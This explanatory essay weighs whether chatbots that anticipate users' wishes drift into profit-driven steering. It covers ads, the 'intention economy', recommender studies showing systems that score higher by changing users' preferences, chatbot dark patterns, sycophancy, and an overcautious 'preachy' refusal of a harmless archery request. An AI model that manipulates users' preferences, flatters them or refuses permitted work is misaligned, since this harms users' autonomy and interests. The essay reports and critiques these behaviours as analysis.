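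Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because answers fitted people's preferences better when the assistant had asked questions first. But people seem to have assumed that because the assistant got their preferences right, it had also got the requirements right. An assistant that helps people express what they want can therefore make them less likely to notice when it gives them something else.

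### Users who can leave

Defenders of anticipation reply that a company can't get away with this for long, because users who feel cheated will leave. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made the classic version of this argument in 1981. They argued that a seller who could cheat customers without legal penalty will still treat them well if the future profit from keeping them exceeds the gain from cheating.

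Steering a chatbot user is profitable only if the company's immediate gain exceeds the future profit from that user multiplied by the chance that the user notices and leaves. In the earlier examples, recommending the more expensive running shoes brought in an extra $2 of commission, and a subscriber was worth $50, so the company would lose money if more than 4% of the people it steered noticed and left. The risk could be greater, since a single news report might also drive away people the company had never steered.

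Users made OpenAI change course in August 2025. When the company released GPT-5 on August 7, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested on Reddit and X. Some had built their work around the old model, and others missed its warmth or felt they had lost a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and he later said that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

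On the service view, the protesters knew what they valued and the company had to listen. But that spring OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the same model for being sycophantic, so some protesters may have been missing the flattery. Altman acknowledged the difficulty a few days after the launch, when he wrote that it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudged them, without their knowing, away from their long-term well-being.

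The protest is also a poor guide to how users would respond to steering. Users could see that GPT-4o had disappeared from the menu overnight and that its replacement sounded different, but they would have no such sign of a slight bias toward expensive shoes. In Yang's investment experiment, people whose assistant had quietly altered their letter were no more likely to feel that it had questioned their decision. Even users who do notice may stay, because a rival would have to learn about them from scratch. If only 1% notice and leave, the company gains $2 per steered user and loses an expected 50 cents.

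### Revenue that pays for free access

Running a chatbot costs money whether or not its users can pay. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) said ads would let more people use the company's tools with fewer limits or without paying. By then, OpenAI had launched its low-cost plan, Go, in 171 countries and was bringing it to the United States at $8 a month. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places wider access within a larger argument that many people should be able to use AI and help shape it, so that its benefits do not go to a few.

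The argument is strongest for people who can't afford a subscription. If anticipation helps beginners most, a free version with memory may do more good than a better paid version. Ads can also be useful in themselves. In one of OpenAI's mock-ups, someone asks for recipes for a Mexican dinner party and sees a labelled ad for hot sauce below the answer.

Free users in OpenAI's test could also turn ads off in return for fewer free messages each day, or pay for a plan without ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. These are the company's own measures, and they would look the same if ads influenced people without their noticing.

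The need for revenue is a better reason to show ads than to choose them using what a chatbot remembers about a person. The hot sauce ad depends only on the current question. Ads based on a long personal history would probably earn more and so could pay for more free use, but they would also give advertisers more influence over the user. That burden would fall mostly on people who can't afford to avoid it, though OpenAI lets users turn off personalisation.

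### Respect for what people choose

Suppose the dinner planner orders a takeaway every Wednesday, and the chatbot refuses to suggest one because it has concluded that the user really wants to cook. The chatbot might be right, but most people would resent the refusal. Defenders of anticipation hold that adults are entitled to make choices others think unwise, and that a company also fails to respect autonomy when it overrides those choices for the user's own good. The economist Robert Sugden argues this more generally in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He doubts that experts can find "true" preferences beneath people's choices, and thinks economists should value people's opportunities to get what they want, even when those wants are inconsistent.

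OpenAI said users found GPT-5.2 Instant overly cautious and "preachy". In its demonstration, a user asked for help calculating trajectories for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long explanation of what it would not do, while its successor agreed to help and asked for details such as the arrow's speed and the distance. There were safety reasons for this caution, but the user had given no sign of wanting to hurt anyone.

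However, a choice made under influence is weak evidence of what someone wants. If the chatbot suggests a takeaway at half past seven every Wednesday, the user's orders partly reflect the suggestion. A system that learns from those orders will give more weight to a preference it helped to create. Accepting an answer is no better evidence, since the participants in Zheng's experiment accepted answers that broke their own requirements. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that AI was undermining users' judgement, and found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this (*Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, 2026).

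### OpenAI's attempt at a middle position

In its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI tries to respect people's choices without taking every choice at face value. It published a new version on October 29, 2026, and argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The foundation of the Spec's five core values is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

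In a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says a model should consider how the user might respond to new information or more time to think. It should not follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval. It also should not privately decide what someone "really" wants, because this risks paternalism. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

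The new section on context applies this to memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the model should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and should not turn a single request into a lasting preference. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions, so the vegetarian who asks for chicken on Friday should get chicken. The model should also ask before it acts on anything uncertain, sensitive or costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

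As written, these rules answer several of the objections to anticipation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The angry email is arguably one of the obvious ones, since a brief warning barely inconveniences the user. The right response is less clear when someone who asked for help to cook more orders a takeaway for the tenth Wednesday.

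The Spec also covers how models behave, whereas OpenAI's staff choose the default settings of its products. For example, when they changed the default for health data in September, they used a prediction about new users to make a decision that those users had not yet made themselves.

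## The case that prediction for profit becomes steering

Choosing a default setting for new users is a fairly mild use of prediction. Critics of anticipation worry that companies will go further and use their predictions to bring about the choices that earn them the most. They argue that the business model pushes companies to do this, whether or not anyone there intends it.

### A market in intentions

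In December 2024, University of Cambridge researchers Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn named this worry in their paper *Beware the Intention Economy*. The paper describes a coming market in signals of intent, meaning any evidence of what a person plans to do, from a request for a hotel to the way they complain about work. Companies would gather these signals in conversation, forecast the person's plans and sell the forecasts to businesses, perhaps before the person had decided anything.

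Advertisers today mostly buy attention. They bid for a space on a web page as it loads, or rent a billboard for next month, and the audience can look away. In an intention economy, they would bid for a result, such as a cinema ticket sold, and an assistant would use data about the user to work towards it.

Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025) quotes two examples from the paper. In the first, an assistant asks whether the user has thought about seeing Spiderman tonight, which is close to an ordinary advertisement. In the second, it recalls that the user mentioned feeling overworked and asks, "shall I book you that movie ticket we'd talked about?" It times the offer for when the user is tired and presents the sale as a plan they had already half made. It could also fit its wording to the user's age, politics and taste for flattery. The user might well enjoy the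 film, but they couldn't tell whether the assistant suggested it because they needed a rest or because the cinema had outbid a restaurant.

Chaudhary and Penn think such a system could affect what people "want to want", a phrase they take from an earlier writer on the attention economy. A film advertisement usually reaches someone who already has some idea of how to spend the evening, whereas an assistant that helps a tired person work out what kind of evening they need takes part in forming that idea. The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* extends this speculation to companies that map how a person's questions develop and then profit from what that person is about to ask.

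The two researchers cite statements and projects from several companies as early signs of this market. The University of Cambridge summarised these examples. In 2023 OpenAI appealed for "data that expresses human intention", and a product director at Shopify, which runs software for online shops, spoke of chatbots coming in "to explicitly get the user's intent". Nvidia's chief executive has talked about using language models to figure out people's intentions and desires. Meta released a dataset on understanding human intent in 2021 and later built CICERO, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy by inferring other players' plans and persuading them. Apple's App Intents, which connects apps to its assistant Siri, lets developers supply predictions of what someone might do next.

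These examples show that companies want to know what people intend, but any useful assistant has to know that. They are weaker evidence that companies plan to sell that knowledge. OpenAI, for instance, asked for training material such as long pieces of writing and conversations. Chaudhary and Penn themselves called the intention economy "more aspiration than reality", and Penn said the developments were not necessarily bad.

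The term "intention economy" originally meant a marketplace driven by customers when the writer Doc Searls coined it in 2006, according to Huge's *From Attention to Intention Economy*. An assistant could also serve that kind of market, by telling several cinemas what its user wants and letting them compete on price. The same information would then benefit the user, who would decide who received it and on what terms.

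### From forecasting behaviour to changing it

Chaudhary and Penn owe much to Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), Zuboff defined surveillance capitalism as a system in which companies take people's private experience without asking and treat it as "free raw material" for data about behaviour. By her account, Google found that it was collecting more data than it needed to run its services, used the surplus to predict what people would do, and sold the predictions to advertisers. Zuboff calls markets for such predictions "behavioral futures markets".

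Companies in these markets compete to make the best predictions. At first they can improve by collecting more data, but according to Zuboff they eventually found they also had to intervene in people's behaviour. A company can be most certain of what someone will do when it has helped cause them to do it. Zuboff says companies therefore moved from monitoring people to learning how to "tune, herd, and condition" them with cues, rewards and punishments. Charging advertisers for each sale, as ChatGPT now does with some advertisers, can encourage this because the company earns as much from persuading someone to buy as from finding someone who already wanted to.

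Zuboff thinks this takes away people's "right to the future tense", meaning their ability to picture a future for themselves and act to make it real. In a passage of the book that appears in Outlook Business' *All-seeing glass eye*, she also warns against mistaking the "chirpy service" of Amazon's Alexa for real intimacy. Chaudhary and Penn use her term "market avatar" for an assistant that steers conversations on behalf of businesses.

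Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) apply the argument to chatbots that seem human. In *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, they argue that people who treat a chatbot as a friend give its maker more reliable data and are less inclined to support regulation. They infer this largely from research on earlier technologies and say it is too early to analyse reliably how AI affects people's thinking.

Barcay (2025) gives perhaps the most forceful version of this argument in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It’s Going to Be a Disaster*. Barcay, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, imagines a 22-year-old asking a chatbot how to impress in a first job interview. The chatbot advises her to start with her clothes. She would read the same sentence whether the advice was sensible or the chatbot had learned to bring up clothes because fashion retailers spend more on advertising than career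 counsellors do.

Barcay mainly argues that a chatbot needs the same knowledge of a person to help them as to manipulate them. As he puts it, "The caring therapist and the skilled con artist draw from the same toolkit". If he is right, a company can't remove its chatbot's power to steer people without also making it less helpful, so how the chatbot uses that power depends heavily on what the company rewards. Barcay expects that if advertising revenue becomes an important measure of success, chatbots will learn ways of influencing people that no engineer designed.

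Conversable Economist only partly accepts that any of this is new, noting that Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* described the manipulation of consumers' desires in 1957. Critics can answer that a chatbot, unlike a magazine advertisement, can ask users why they feel tired, remember their answers and change its message the same day. These abilities give chatbots more opportunities to persuade, but they don't show how much more persuasive chatbots are.

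### How a system can score higher by changing its users

Computer scientists have made this argument more precisely for recommender systems, the software that chooses which articles or videos to show someone. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observe that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. They add that the same problem can arise when developers train a system on human feedback, because the system could do better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

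Some invented numbers for the dinner planner illustrate this. Each evening the user wants either to cook or to order a takeaway, and the chatbot scores a point if its suggestion works out. Let p be the share of evenings on which the user wants to cook, a the chance that a recipe works out and b the chance that a takeaway does. The average score is then p × a + (1 − p) × b. Recipes often fail because an ingredient is missing or a child won't eat the result, so a is 60%, while b is 90%. If the user wants to cook on 80% of evenings, the score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

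The chatbot could raise its score to 0.84 by improving its recipes until 82.5% of them work, or by leaving the recipes alone and getting the user to want takeaways on 80% of evenings. Suppose the user, on reflection, values a successful home-cooked dinner at two points and a successful takeaway at one.

| | Evenings the user wants to cook | Recipes that work | Chatbot's average score | Average value to the user |
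|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 60% | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| After better recipes | 80% | 82.5% | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| After a change in tastes | 20% | 60% | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Changing the user's tastes earns the same score as improving the recipes, but it leaves the user worse off than before instead of better off. A company that looked only at the score could not tell which of the two it had done.

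Changing someone's tastes takes time, so the outcome also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose the chatbot has to spend ten evenings pushing takeaways at a user who mostly wants to cook, and its average score drops to 0.5 during that time. A system that maximised each evening's score separately would not start. Over 30 evenings, however, the push would score 10 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.84 = 21.8 points, compared with 30 × 0.66 = 19.8 for serving the user's original wants. Its running total would be higher from the 19th evening.

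This example also weakens the argument that users will leave a company that steers them. The user whose tastes have changed now gets what they want more often, so they have less reason to complain or cancel, and ratings and retention could both improve.

But the example depends on the user valuing cooking more. If they valued both kinds of dinner equally, the change in tastes would be good for them, since more of their dinners would work out. People often come to like things because someone suggested them, and Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. But the score is the same whether a user has discovered something better or been worn down.

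Whether a system will find the second method depends on how developers train it. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learning method can find that behaviour, and pursued if the system does it. In one of their tests, a program had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for each was always zero. If it guessed more than 0.5 for one number, it lost some accuracy in that round but made the other number easier to predict in the next.

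Programs almost never used this trick when trained in the ordinary way, but they often did when the researchers trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. When the researchers tried the same procedure in a simulated news service, predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, even though success was measured in the same way as before.

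A company that tries out several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best retention after a month is doing something loosely similar, and nobody there would need to know why that version won. The researchers built their simulation on the assumption that seeing an article makes people more interested in its topic, so it can't show how strongly real readers respond. Their proposed remedy, moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

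In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared simulated recommenders that planned over different time horizons. The one that planned for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, and one that planned only one step ahead scored 5.71. Judged by the preferences users started with, the same recommendations scored −0.08 for the long-term system and 1.99 for the one-step system. The one-step system also shifted users' preferences, but less.

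Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-term planner that got credit for serving users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. It scored 6.21 on the original preferences, far higher than either of the others. Its engagement score was 5.28, about 30% below the unrestricted planner's. The researchers describe this as a slight sacrifice, but a company that earns its money from engagement would hardly consider it slight.

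The researchers designed the simulation so that some preferences made users more predictable and the planner would exploit this. They acknowledge that real people may behave differently, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. The experiments show that ordinary scoring rules can reward a system for changing its users, but not that any chatbot on the market does so.

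### A catalogue of dark patterns

Other critics start from the products themselves. A dark pattern is a design that leads users to act against their own intentions, usually for the provider's profit, such as a website that makes it easy to subscribe and hard to cancel. In May 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, listed 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) collected patterns that researchers had described in websites, games and other technologies, selected those relevant to chatbots, looked for examples, and sorted the results into five groups.

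The first group concerns data and memory. When a tester told Meta AI that they wanted to share a secret, it replied "your secret's safe with me", although company staff may be able to read such chats. The second group concerns misleading information and design. When ChatGPT suggests taking a break from a long conversation, it shows a large black button labelled "Keep chatting", while the option to stop is small text reading "This was helpful".

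Patterns in the third group sacrifice autonomy to engagement, as when ChatGPT ended an answer by hinting at something more and offering to reveal it. The fourth group involves false emotional connection, as when companion chatbots make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The fifth involves money. According to a complaint that advocates filed about the company, the companion app Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require a paid subscription.

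Some of the other examples are less convincing. After a question about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, the furniture already in it and the budget. Joshi and colleagues classify this as a way of getting people to share more than they intended, though they accept that such questions can be helpful. The dinner planner's chatbot would have to ask similar questions. Whether the questions help users or exploit them depends partly on what the company later does with the answers, which a tester can't see from the conversation. The list also includes hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce, but companies often want these as little as users do.

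A list of possible patterns can't show how common they are. For that, researchers would need to count how many conversations in a representative sample contained each pattern. Joshi and colleagues say their examples are indicative and might not recur if someone repeated the prompts, and they call the effects on users hypothetical. Yet they also write of the "prevalence" of dark patterns already built into chatbots, which their method couldn't establish. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* went further, saying the researchers had studied how chatbots "prey on people’s emotions".

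The patterns closest to the steering argument are among those with the least evidence. One is tailoring emotional appeals to a user's history, such as bringing up their past loneliness to keep them talking. The report describes this as a risk and gives no documented case. Another is targeting people when they are vulnerable, such as showing them an ad when their self-esteem is low. Joshi and colleagues say they have no evidence of companies using this tactic. They also have not seen a chatbot company demand payment to preserve a user's memories or a familiar character, though they think this could happen.

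Defenders of the list can reply that engineers also check for faults that haven't yet caused an accident. Joshi and colleagues add that designs which are harmless separately can become harmful together. A lonely person might welcome a chatbot's affection and not mind ads, but find it hard to resist when the affectionate chatbot recommends a purchase. A designer can rule out a plainly wrong practice without knowing how common it is, but regulators with limited staff need to know which patterns affect the most people.

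### How much of the forecast has come true

When Chaudhary and Penn wrote about the tired filmgoer, ChatGPT's memory was a list of saved notes and the chatbot carried no ads. ChatGPT now has much of what their example requires. It can draw on a remark from an old conversation, its dots can message some users first, and advertisers can bid for sales. But in the example, the cinema's payment also influences what the assistant itself suggests. OpenAI promises to keep payments out of ChatGPT's answers, and neither Chaudhary and Penn nor Barcay documents a chatbot company breaking such a promise.

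In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to steer is clearly present wherever a company earns more from one choice than from another. Whether the incentive is revealed, meaning that the chatbot acts on it, depends on what the company rewards in training and in choosing between versions of a product. Companies disclose this only in part, which is why Barcay wants them to say which signals they optimise for. No one has measured whether any chatbot acts on the incentive by gradually changing what its users want.

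Critics say they would expect this lack of evidence. Zuboff compares the relationship between companies and users to a one-way mirror, and argues that Google hid its methods from the beginning because it knew people wouldn't agree to them. However, a critic who expects steering to be invisible could make the same accusation against an honest company, so secrecy can't count as evidence of guilt.

A company could test for gradual steering by withholding personalised suggestions from a random group of users. Some months later, it could ask both these users and the others what they want and whether they are glad to want it. If the two groups' answers matched, the critics' case would be weaker. Outsiders could survey users too, but only the company can randomly choose who receives the suggestions.

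## The case that different duties and incentives can separate the two

The therapist and the con artist in Barcay's comparison have the same skills but work under different conditions. The therapist has professional duties, can lose a licence for breaking them, and earns nothing extra if the client buys a new suit. A middle view holds that chatbots could work under conditions like the therapist's. On this view, anticipation is acceptable if the chatbot serves the user's interests and something more than goodwill holds the company to that. This could be a duty of loyalty, a different training target, or revenue from something other than advertising.

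### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone who makes decisions that affect another person's important interests and must put that person first, as a lawyer must for a client. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that companies running AI assistants can owe their users this kind of duty. The company controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. Users can't inspect either, and they rely on the assistant more the longer they use it.

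Control and reliance are not enough to make a company a fiduciary, since employers have power over their staff without owing them this kind of loyalty. For Lange, the deciding factor is that the company has led users to expect it to act for them. A company can do this without signing anything, by designing an assistant that seems attentive and encourages people to depend on it. Small print denying any such promise may not cancel that expectation. The case for fiduciary status would be weak for a tool used in a single session. It would be strong enough for a general-purpose assistant that someone has customised, told about their life and used for months, so the dinner planner's chatbot would probably qualify too.

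The duty of loyalty allows companies to profit but forbids them to let their interest in engagement shape the assistant at users' expense. A company can breach it without harming anyone. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiaries could not rely on her judgement. This would avoid the critics' main difficulty, which is that nobody has measured whether chatbots gradually change what people want. A reviewer would only have to show that a conflicting interest had shaped the company's decisions.

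Whether a company's incentives conflict with its duty to users depends largely on how it measures success. Measures of whether users benefited create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows where the ratings mislead and doesn't correct for this because doing so would reduce engagement. Retention targets create a conflict as soon as they influence how the assistant behaves. OpenAI's 2025 target of 5% more daily users would create one if it guided ChatGPT's training, and the same would be true of a similar target at a company without ads.

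Fiduciary law gives companies an order in which to deal with such conflicts. They must eliminate a conflict if they can, and otherwise keep it from influencing their decisions. If they can't do that either, they must stop the activity. Few companies could stop wanting their customers to return, so Lange's practical measures aim to limit the influence of that wish:

- The teams responsible for engagement would be separate from those that decide how the assistant treats users.
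- Independent reviewers would check training and testing against users' interests.
- The company would record the reasons for its decisions so that reviewers or regulators could examine them later.
- Identifiable people would be accountable for each decision.

In the dinner example, a team with a retention target could not decide whether the chatbot suggests a takeaway at half past seven.

Lange doubts that this would be enough with current technology. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can abolish one and keep the other. In a chatbot, engagement may be part of what the training optimised, and developers struggle to separate it from the advice. A strict reading of the duty would then require companies to stop optimising assistants for engagement, which would forbid much of what the industry does. Elsewhere Lange says more mildly that commercial interests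 may be present as long as they do not override the user's, which would leave much to be argued case by case.

Lange derives three further duties from the same relationship. Care requires companies to look for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice. Good faith limits the purposes for which a company may change an assistant that people already use. Candour requires companies to tell users about important changes, so OpenAI would have had to warn users before it removed GPT-4o as an option in August 2025.

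In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms in general as fiduciaries. They doubted that anyone could enforce the duty on such a scale, and feared that it would displace stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people rely on over time, and by proposing it in addition to regulation and competition policy. But Lange warns that companies could adopt some of the measures, claim to have complied and leave the conflict in place.

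### Why more use can mean less benefit

Users' behaviour can mislead even a loyal company about what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. They designed their model for feeds of posts and videos, and they assume that the platform's only aim is to benefit its users, so any harm in the model comes from misreading people.

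The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, there is a probability q that the considered self still has something to gain from the session. While it does, each item is worth v on average, and the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing, but the user still gives up W for each one. The impulsive self ignores these values. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", an item draws it straight on to the next one, and the user stays regardless of what the considered self wants.

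On average, the number of items a person uses is

1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

and the net benefit to the considered self is

(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the considered self wanted, and the second covers the items beyond those. The formulas apply loosely to a chatbot if each exchange counts as an item and W is 1. The other numbers are invented.

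| Version of the chatbot | q | v | p | Exchanges | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Useful for longer | 2/3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Harder to stop using | 1/2 | 3 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Slower to finish the job | 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Much harder to stop using | 1/2 | 3 | 4/5 | 6 | 0 |

In the three middle rows, the company sees the same rise from two exchanges to three. Users gain 50% in the first of these rows and lose 25% in the other two. A chatbot could become harder to stop using if it ended its answers by hinting at something more, as Joshi and colleagues saw ChatGPT do. It could take longer to finish the job if it presented a week's dinners one at a time.

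The last row bears on the argument that users can leave. People in this model stay away only if they expect a visit to leave them worse off. If a company keeps making its chatbot harder to stop using, conversations get longer until users gain nothing from them, and users quit if stopping becomes even slightly harder. The freedom to leave ensures that a chatbot is no worse for users than doing something else, but the company could still take away almost all of its value to them.

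Moreishness isn't always bad. In another of the paper's examples, more compelling content is also more valuable, and users do best with a moderate amount of both. The model assumes that the considered self knows what the person really wants, which Sugden would dispute, and that preferences stay fixed.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a company to tell these cases apart. It could ask people how satisfied they were after long and short sessions, or ask how much they would like to use the product and compare that with how much they actually use it. In the "harder to stop using" row, users want two exchanges and have three. But a company should not aim only to minimise unwanted use, because people who never open the app also have no unwanted use.

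### Training for the longer term

Some researchers want companies to train chatbots on this kind of evidence. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should offer at least one widely available mode designed to support users' long-term well-being instead of winning approval of the next reply. The mode would be optional and meant for relationships, habits and hard decisions. Ordinary preference training would remain reasonable for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge the result at once.

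In one example, a user keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals, and it replies that the other person is probably just busy. That is reasonable to say once, and a rater would probably like it. But over several weeks, the same reply can keep the user from facing the situation honestly, and rating each answer separately would not reveal the problem.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could reward chatbots for benefiting users. The cheapest scores individual replies for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's point of view. A more expensive method trains a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, which gives the chatbot feedback along the way. The most expensive compares whole conversations and favours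 those that leave people with less regret or greater clarity. Developers would have to collect these judgements over time, for instance by asking volunteers again days or weeks later.

Users would also choose a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. The Model Spec leaves unclear what a chatbot should do when someone who wanted help cooking more often asks it to order a takeaway for the tenth Wednesday. These roles offer one answer. A concierge would place the order, while a coach might first mention the user's goal, then place the order if the user still wanted it.

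Anderson and colleagues argue for such a mode but do not report training it or testing it on anyone. They accept that follow-up answers would be noisy, too few people might respond, and collecting the answers could intrude on privacy. They reply that companies already train on indirect measures such as engagement, which also affect people's lives and get little scrutiny.

A longer horizon also raises the problem seen in the recommender simulations, where the system that planned furthest ahead shifted people's preferences most. A chatbot rewarded when users report little regret a month later could give better advice, or it could make them easier to please. Anderson and colleagues would treat truthfulness and users' agency as separate targets and set explicit limits on manipulation. Developers would then need a reliable way to detect manipulation, which is difficult when users sincerely say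 they are content.

### The risk of paternalism

A company that trains a chatbot to improve people's lives has to decide what counts as an improvement. Anderson and colleagues try to leave that decision largely with the user, who picks the mode, gets a short reason whenever the chatbot pushes back, and can overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want auditors to examine those defaults and labels too.

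Lange is stricter about products that people already use. Suppose a company makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this will be good for users. It expects engagement to fall, and it announces the change and its reasons in advance. Lange thinks the company would still breach the duty of good faith, even if it was right about what was good for users, because they never authorised it to impose its view of how they should use the assistant. The company could offer an assistant that pushes back more to users who want one, but it could not make that change for everyone. Changes that the law requires, or that prevent abuse, are exempt.

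One drawback of leaving the choice to users is that people who keep asking for reassurance may be the least likely to switch on a coach mode that withholds it. A company could suggest the mode to them once and explain why, but it would also be steering them if it kept asking until they agreed.

### Revenue without advertising

A company is more likely to accept these limits if it loses little money by doing so. In February 2026, Anthropic ruled out sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, advertisers' influence on its answers, and product placements that users hadn't asked for. Its main example was a user who has trouble sleeping. A chatbot without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

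Anthropic conceded that clearly labelled or opt-in ads might avoid some of these problems, but it rejected them too, arguing that ads tend to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on them. It still wants Claude to help people shop, provided the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. The statement does not cover sales commissions, which could still give Anthropic a reason to favour the more expensive running shoes.

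The promise still held in late November 2026. Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public contained no ad-supported plan or sponsored answers, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* page lists a free version, several paid plans and charges for developers, but nothing funded by ads. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that the company continued to rule out ads, though going public and its heavy financial commitments could make that position harder to maintain.

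Anthropic left room to change course by saying it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. Its costs might be one reason. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to $895.4 billion of computing (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Ads would do little to cover those costs, however. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so an ad business as large as ChatGPT's would add less than 5%.

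Anthropic would also struggle to build an advertising business that large. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer described Claude as "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". The company therefore gives up little by refusing ads, which makes its promise easier to believe but also makes its example weak evidence of whether OpenAI could serve more than a billion people a week without them. Anthropic says it may offer cheaper subscriptions and regional pricing, but neither helps people who can't pay at all and depend on a free version that other customers fund.

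Critics of the ad-free model point out that subscriptions also reward retention, and Anderson and colleagues add that pay-per-use encourages more use even when less would be better. Subscriptions can also create a different conflict, because a company that charges a flat fee can save money by delivering less than its customers expected. A US judge has dismissed some claims but allowed key ones to go ahead in a lawsuit over Anthropic's promise of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Max plan, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*.

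Still, customers can usually tell when they have run out of messages, whereas someone who can't sleep has no easy way to tell that the advice favours a mattress company. Dropping ads removes a third party that pays to influence the user, but the company still has an interest in retention and may still misread heavy use as satisfaction, which in Kleinberg's model can happen without any profit motive.

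Anthropic also profits from criticising ads. It promoted its position with a Super Bowl commercial that joked about ads in AI conversations, according to Value the Markets' *Claude Remains Ad-Free While Rivals Explore Advertising Opportunities*. This commercial interest is a reason to check Anthropic's arguments carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong. The publicity may make Anthropic more likely to keep its promise of no ads, since customers who chose Claude for that reason would notice if some appeared. But the promise attracts customers only while rivals show ads and people mind them.

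### Loyalty to users and duties to shareholders

Khan and Pozen also objected to fiduciary duties for technology companies because directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who may profit from practices that loyalty to users would forbid. One reply is that directors have to pursue profit within the law. If a legislature imposed a duty of loyalty to users, shareholders could not demand that a company break it, just as they cannot demand that it evade taxes. This reply doesn't work for a duty that a company has adopted voluntarily, because its directors can drop it when it becomes expensive.

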